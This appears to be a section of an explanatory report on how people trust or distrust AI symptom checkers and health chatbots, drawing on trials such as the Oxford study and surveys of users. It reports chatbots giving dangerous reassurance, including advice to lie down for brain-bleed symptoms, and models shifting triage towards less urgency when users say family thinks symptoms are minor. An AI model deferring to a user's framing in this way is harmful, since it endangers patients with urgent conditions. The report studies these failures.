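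Few of the features that developers add to these tools have worked as well as first-person expressions of uncertainty. The best evidence for hedging comes from *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had similar effects, but they were weaker and not statistically significant.

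Confidence figures have worked less well. In the mole experiment by Xu's team, wrong verdicts misled people even when a confidence level appeared beside them. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which the accuracy people observed often outweighed the accuracy and confidence the system stated. A classifier can also give a wrong verdict with high confidence, and a second figure that warns of this, like the reliability score in the skin-lesion study, may only confuse people.

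Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found disclaimers in about 26% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in about 1% in 2025. Developers have since replaced those models, so today's share could be different. Some users may take a missing disclaimer as a sign that the advice is now safe to follow.

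It is unclear whether that decline does much harm. Like the AI label in the previous section, a disclaimer on every answer lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike, if it lowers trust at all. Warnings about specific weaknesses might work better. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people looked for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted it more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot did much better when its answer was wrong. A photo app that warned "less accurate on dark skin" or "unreliable for moles under a nail" would encourage that kind of doubt, provided the developer had tested for those weaknesses.

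### Whether it does users good to see a mistake

Some overtrust seems to come from never having seen a tool fail, so an occasional visible mistake may be healthy. In the athlete's foot experiment, most people dropped a correct answer because an app they had never used contradicted it. An obvious error beforehand might have made them more likely to keep their answer. Reichenbach and colleagues observed roughly this effect, as failures also made people less likely to accept the machine's recommendations uncritically.

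How much one mistake should change a user's mind depends on what they knew before. Take the hypothetical 100 symptom checkers from the discussion of certificates, of which 40 are right 90% of the time and 60 are right half the time. Someone who picks one at random has a 40% chance of getting a good one. If its first answer is wrong, that chance drops to 12%, so giving up on the checker is reasonable. But if the user has already confirmed ten right answers in a row, the chance that the checker is good is over 99%, and one mistake only lowers it to about 98%, so giving up on it then would be an overreaction. In some studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the tools were performing within the expected range, which looks like the same kind of overreaction.

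Home users can rarely confirm whether a symptom checker's answer was right, so they mostly rely on a vague impression that it has been fine so far. They can also learn little from one mistake about a rash about how well the checker will assess chest pain.

The errors that users notice are also unrepresentative. When a checker sends someone to a doctor needlessly, the user often finds out within the hour. When it wrongly reassures someone, the illness may pass by itself, or show up months later when nobody remembers the app. In Donner-Banzhoff's calculation, the cautious checker refers 67 people out of 100 who didn't need to go, and wrongly reassures 2. If everybody followed its advice, nearly all the errors they could see would be false alarms. They would learn to discount its warnings, which would be reasonable in that case.

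Users' good experiences can be misleading when a tool reassures too easily. If 1,000 people fall ill at home and five have an emergency, a tool that advised all of them to stay in bed would miss only five emergencies. Most of the other 995 people would get better and think well of the tool, but their experience would be almost worthless as evidence that it gives the right advice in an emergency.

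No single user can correct this by paying closer attention, because the pattern appears only across many people. A developer could see it by asking users a week later what the illness turned out to be, though some would not answer, perhaps especially those who had ended up in hospital. Publishing the results by type of complaint would then show users the errors that other people had met, including ones they could never have noticed themselves.

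## Acting on the advice: too much trust and too little

A user of a self-diagnosis tool has to give it the relevant information, understand its reply, decide whether to believe it, and then act. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the wrong care, and only some of these mistakes involve trust.

A student who gets a sudden, violent headache might consult a symptom checker and still not go to hospital, for several reasons. He might forget to type "suddenly", or stop reading the list of possible causes at migraine, before he reaches bleeding in the brain. He might dismiss a warning to go to hospital, which is undertrust, or believe a mistaken reassurance, which is overtrust. Or he might believe the warning but stay at home because he is afraid of the bill. Better-calibrated trust would help only if he had dismissed the warning or believed the reassurance.

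In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 24 people in Germany go through these steps with ChatGPT or Ada, a well-regarded symptom checker, while thinking aloud about a written case. People who felt sure of their own assessment, often because they had had similar symptoms before, saw no need for a tool. The rest used the tool to gather and narrow down the possibilities but made the final decision themselves. They readily accepted advice that fitted what they already knew.

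When the advice conflicted with their own view or listed too many possibilities, some participants stopped weighing it and decided to see a doctor quickly. One was fairly sure the case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. This participant still thought those diagnoses were wrong but felt "so confused now" and chose more urgent care. A tool can therefore cause a needless visit even when the user doesn't believe its diagnoses.

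### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports the largest test of the whole sequence, a randomised trial. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, choosing from five levels that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could point to.

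The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults, matched to the national population, and gave each up to two scenarios to treat as their own illness. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

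The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The first two columns of figures show how the models did without a human user, and the last column shows how often a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
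| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

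The fall from 95% to 34%, which attracted the most attention, is in naming conditions, and part of it may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that named several had more chances to be right than participants, who named 1.33 on average. Choosing the right level of care matters more to someone's health, and the gap there was smaller. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, and participants across all groups 43.0%. Always copying the model's choice would have gained participants about 13 percentage points on average, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it.

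### Where the right answers went

Participants missed relevant conditions for two reasons. Sometimes the chatbot never mentioned one, because it had only the information the participant had typed. In other cases the chatbot mentioned one but the participant left it out. At most about half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition included it in their final answer.

To see why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some relevant information, and seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. One person describing gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's answer could be. These problems are not failures of trust. Doctors deal with them by taking a history, which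 is most of the work of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the one they finally accepted.

The chatbots also made mistakes. One gave a British participant a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. More seriously, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but their transcripts show that only the first person said the headache came on suddenly, the detail a doctor would most want to know. The second still reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, so telling them to lie down was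 dangerous even without that detail.

The participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were right, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This looks like a failure to match trust to individual answers, but it could also be a failure of attention or memory. A GP on the research team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. The researchers did not ask participants which suggestions they had seen and rejected.

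The questionnaire afterwards gave some evidence of overtrust. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the group without a chatbot to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had made no better decisions. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was distrustful enough to hold back a symptom and use it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

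### Would a newer model change the result?

The trial collected its data between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. According to Crooks and Liars (2026), OpenAI made this point when the results came out and said that newer versions were far less likely to make errors in potentially urgent situations. The GP writing for Gavi replies that triage studies of newer versions show the same problems, but doesn't name any of these studies. No repeat of the trial with newer models and human participants appears to have been published yet.

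Testing newer models on their own can't show how well people will do with them. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their performance on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it. Exam scores were no better a guide, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its human users got the matching scenario right.

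Better models could still help if they ask better questions. A model that responded to "I have a terrible headache" by asking how it started would have recovered the missing detail. But better models may also be swayed by what users tell them. In the evaluation of ChatGPT Health described earlier, adding a line saying that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, as people often do, shifted the triage advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care (an odds ratio of 11.7, with a wide margin of error). *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent models on patients' questions about breathing problems and found that GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency.

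### One tool that did help

Kopka and Wang's team followed their interviews with a randomised trial of 600 people in Germany. Each participant read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw the result from either Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so participants could not leave any out.

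Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT left it almost unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Nearly all of Ada's benefit came from people who could safely stay at home. Among participants with such a case, the share choosing self-care rose from 13.1% to 36.9% after they saw Ada's advice, but fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT. Both tools seemed to help people recognise emergencies, but too few participants had an emergency to be sure.

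Most people kept their first answer, 73% after Ada's advice and 83% after ChatGPT's. According to the paper, people who started out wrong and got correct advice from Ada switched to it only 37% of the time (63 of 170), while those who started out right and got wrong advice kept their answer 72% of the time (21 of 29). These figures would make undertrust the larger problem, but the count of 170 can't be right as printed, since only about 141 of the 301 people in the Ada group started out wrong. The trial as a whole still supports the more modest conclusion that many people keep a mistaken view of how urgent a case is after a good tool contradicts it.

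This is very different from the athlete's foot experiment, where most people switched to match an unknown app, though either choice was defensible in that case.

### What users say they will do

The best recent numbers from outside experiments come from Symptomate, a free public symptom checker. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116,890 completed sessions from January to August 2025. Users could choose a questionnaire or a chatbot, both of which gave advice from the same medical engine. A voluntary survey at the end asked what they planned to do. The table shows the share who planned to follow the advice.

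| Advice | Questionnaire users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| See a doctor | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| Go to the emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

Most people planned to follow advice to stay at home, but most did not plan to follow advice to seek care, especially the most urgent advice. Taken literally, the results mean that about nine in ten people advised by the checker to call an ambulance did not plan to call one.

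There are good reasons not to take it literally. Only 5.9% of questionnaire users and 31.2% of chatbot users answered the survey. Some may have entered symptoms out of curiosity. Someone who planned to take a taxi to hospital instead of an ambulance would presumably count as not following the advice. Nobody checked whether the advice was right. Marecka and two of her three co-authors work for Infermedica, the company behind Symptomate.

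Many of the warnings were probably false alarms, too. The checker told about 23% of survey respondents to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance. Even if 5% of them truly had an emergency, ten times the share that Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues thought possible for illness at home, nearly four in five of those warnings would have been unnecessary. So some of this apparent undertrust may be well-calibrated distrust. But the remaining warnings would have been correct, and a user who ignores a warning can't tell whether it is one of them.

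The chatbot and the questionnaire used the same engine, so if the conversation itself produced the chatbot's higher figures, it made people more willing to follow the advice without making the advice any better. But users chose which version to use, and only 54% of those who started the chatbot finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. The people who finished the chatbot and then answered a survey may just have been the most enthusiastic.

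### What users say they did

Surveys that ask about past behaviour come closer to measuring what people do, although they still rely on memory and honesty. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Yun and Bickmore interpret this as caution, which fits the lower rate of following advice better than the lower rate of checking it.

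*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a West Health-Gallup survey of US adults in which 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said it had led them to skip a provider visit in that time. The accompanying estimate of 14 million people, quoted earlier, looks too high, because West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) estimates that just over 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

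In Britain, King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that 21% of 866 people who had used AI for health advice had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response. On another question, 76% said the AI had encouraged them to see a professional, and 20% said it had not. The 21% covers any time in the past and the American 14% covers one month, so the two aren't comparable.

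Neither survey shows how many of the skipped visits were mistakes, and King's College London notes that some complaints will have been too minor to need a doctor. In the American survey, 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, though they could be wrong about either. Trust explains the skipped visits poorly, since only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. A visit takes time and money, so someone who only partly believes a reassurance may still act on it.

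### Chest pain and a numb arm

Trusting a self-diagnosis tool too much can lead to harm as serious as trusting it too little. Suppose a 58-year-old man feels pressure in his chest after climbing the stairs. He tells a chatbot, adding that his wife thinks it is indigestion, and the chatbot suggests acid reflux and an antacid. He had been about to call an ambulance, but the answer is calm and plausible, so he takes a tablet and lies down. He is having a heart attack, and the longer he waits, the more heart muscle dies.

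Suppose a woman of 63 loses the feeling in one arm for ten minutes, and it returns before she finishes answering a symptom checker's questions. The checker tells her to go to hospital at once, because a short loss of feeling can be a sign of a small, temporary stroke, and the risk of a major one is highest in the next few days. She feels fine, and the same checker once sent her to hospital for a pulled muscle, so she doesn't go. Two days later she has a major stroke.

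The man trusted the chatbot's wrong answer partly because his wife agreed with it. The woman rejected the symptom checker's correct answer because, in her experience, it exaggerated. Without any tool, he would have called an ambulance, so the chatbot made him worse off. She would have stayed at home anyway, so the checker only failed to help her. Regulators deciding whether to allow a tool on the market usually care more about the harm it causes, but people who want fewer strokes have reason to care equally about cases where it fails to help.

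Overcautious mistakes do less damage but affect far more people. A needless emergency visit takes up the patient's day and staff time, and may bring a large bill. Kopka and Wang's result for ChatGPT suggests that chatbots could increase such visits, while Bean and colleagues found no significant sign of this. Anxiety is harder to measure. In the King's College London survey, 18% of people who had used AI for health advice thought it had been bad for their mental health, as did 25% of those aged 18 to 24, although 53% overall thought it had been good. People who worry a lot may also ask for advice most often.

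### Who is more likely to make each mistake

Researchers know much more about who uses these tools than about who uses them badly. The clearest evidence on trust comes from Kopka and colleagues' athlete's foot experiment, in which people with a stronger general tendency to trust reported more trust in the app. So did people with higher eHealth literacy, the ability to find and use health information online. Age, gender and similar characteristics did not affect trust or whether people followed the advice.

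The literacy finding suggests that better-informed users are not necessarily more sceptical. Studies usually measure eHealth literacy by asking people how skilled they think they are, so the scores may partly reflect confidence. In KFF's second 2026 poll, most people who used AI for health information were confident that they could tell true information from false, and KFF suggests that this may be why few of them check it. The athlete's foot experiment used a single mild case, so it can't show whether trusting or literate people are worse at spotting errors or just more willing to follow any advice.

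Access to a doctor affects the consequences of a mistake more clearly than its likelihood. In KFF's March poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without later seeing a doctor. More than half of these younger users therefore did not follow up, compared with about four in ten users of all ages, though younger people are healthier on average and many had less need to. Among recent users in the American survey, 32% of those in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. There is no good evidence that poorer users believe wrong advice more readily, but they are less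 likely to have a doctor who would catch the error.

Lack of time can have the same effect. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment justifies taking time off.

Experience with AI is associated with more use and trust, but no study described here shows that it improves people's judgement of a tool's answers. Experience with an illness probably helps more. Some of the people Kopka and Wang's team interviewed relied on their past experience of similar symptoms, which is sensible for a recurring rash but risky for a headache unlike their usual ones.

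### Which failure costs more

People who worry most about overtrust do so because users can't spot errors. Rebecca Payne, a GP and the lead medical practitioner on the Oxford trial, said in a University of Oxford statement that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous" because it may give a wrong diagnosis or fail to recognise an emergency. On this view, a tool that is safe only with a careful user is not safe for the public, and persuading people to rely on it more would be a mistake.

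The opposite worry is that people ignore good advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues point out that users may disregard even the best tools and so gain nothing from them. A simple calculation shows that this argument gets stronger as the tools improve. Take 100 people with a real emergency, of whom 60 would go to hospital without advice and 40 would stay at home. Suppose the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the users' own, and that people follow advice that contradicts their plans half the time.

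| Emergencies the tool recognises | Would have gone, but believe a false reassurance | Would have stayed, and dismiss a correct warning | Go to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| 90% | 3 | 18 | 75 |

With the weaker tool, too much trust does more harm than too little, and people would be better off without it. With the stronger one, dismissed warnings are six times as common as false reassurances, and 90 people would go to hospital if everybody followed the advice. Under these assumptions, too little trust becomes the more harmful of the two once the tool is better than its users at recognising emergencies.

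But the assumption that people accept warnings as readily as reassurance is generous, because the Symptomate users were much more willing to stay at home than to go to hospital. If people accepted two-thirds of the reassurances and one in nine of the warnings, the tool that recognises 90% of emergencies would keep at home four people who would have gone to hospital and send four who would have stayed at home. The number going to hospital would still be 60, the same as without the tool.

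The main dispute is over how good the tools are in this sense. In written tests, recent products have identified anywhere from about half of emergencies to nearly all of them, and the Oxford trial gives reason to expect less when users describe their own symptoms. Overtrust therefore still seems the more urgent worry for general chatbots, at least until someone has tested a current model with real users. For a symptom checker with a good record and structured questions, such as Ada, the evidence points towards undertrust. The developer's best remedy there may be to reduce false alarms, so that users have more reason to believe the tool's warnings.
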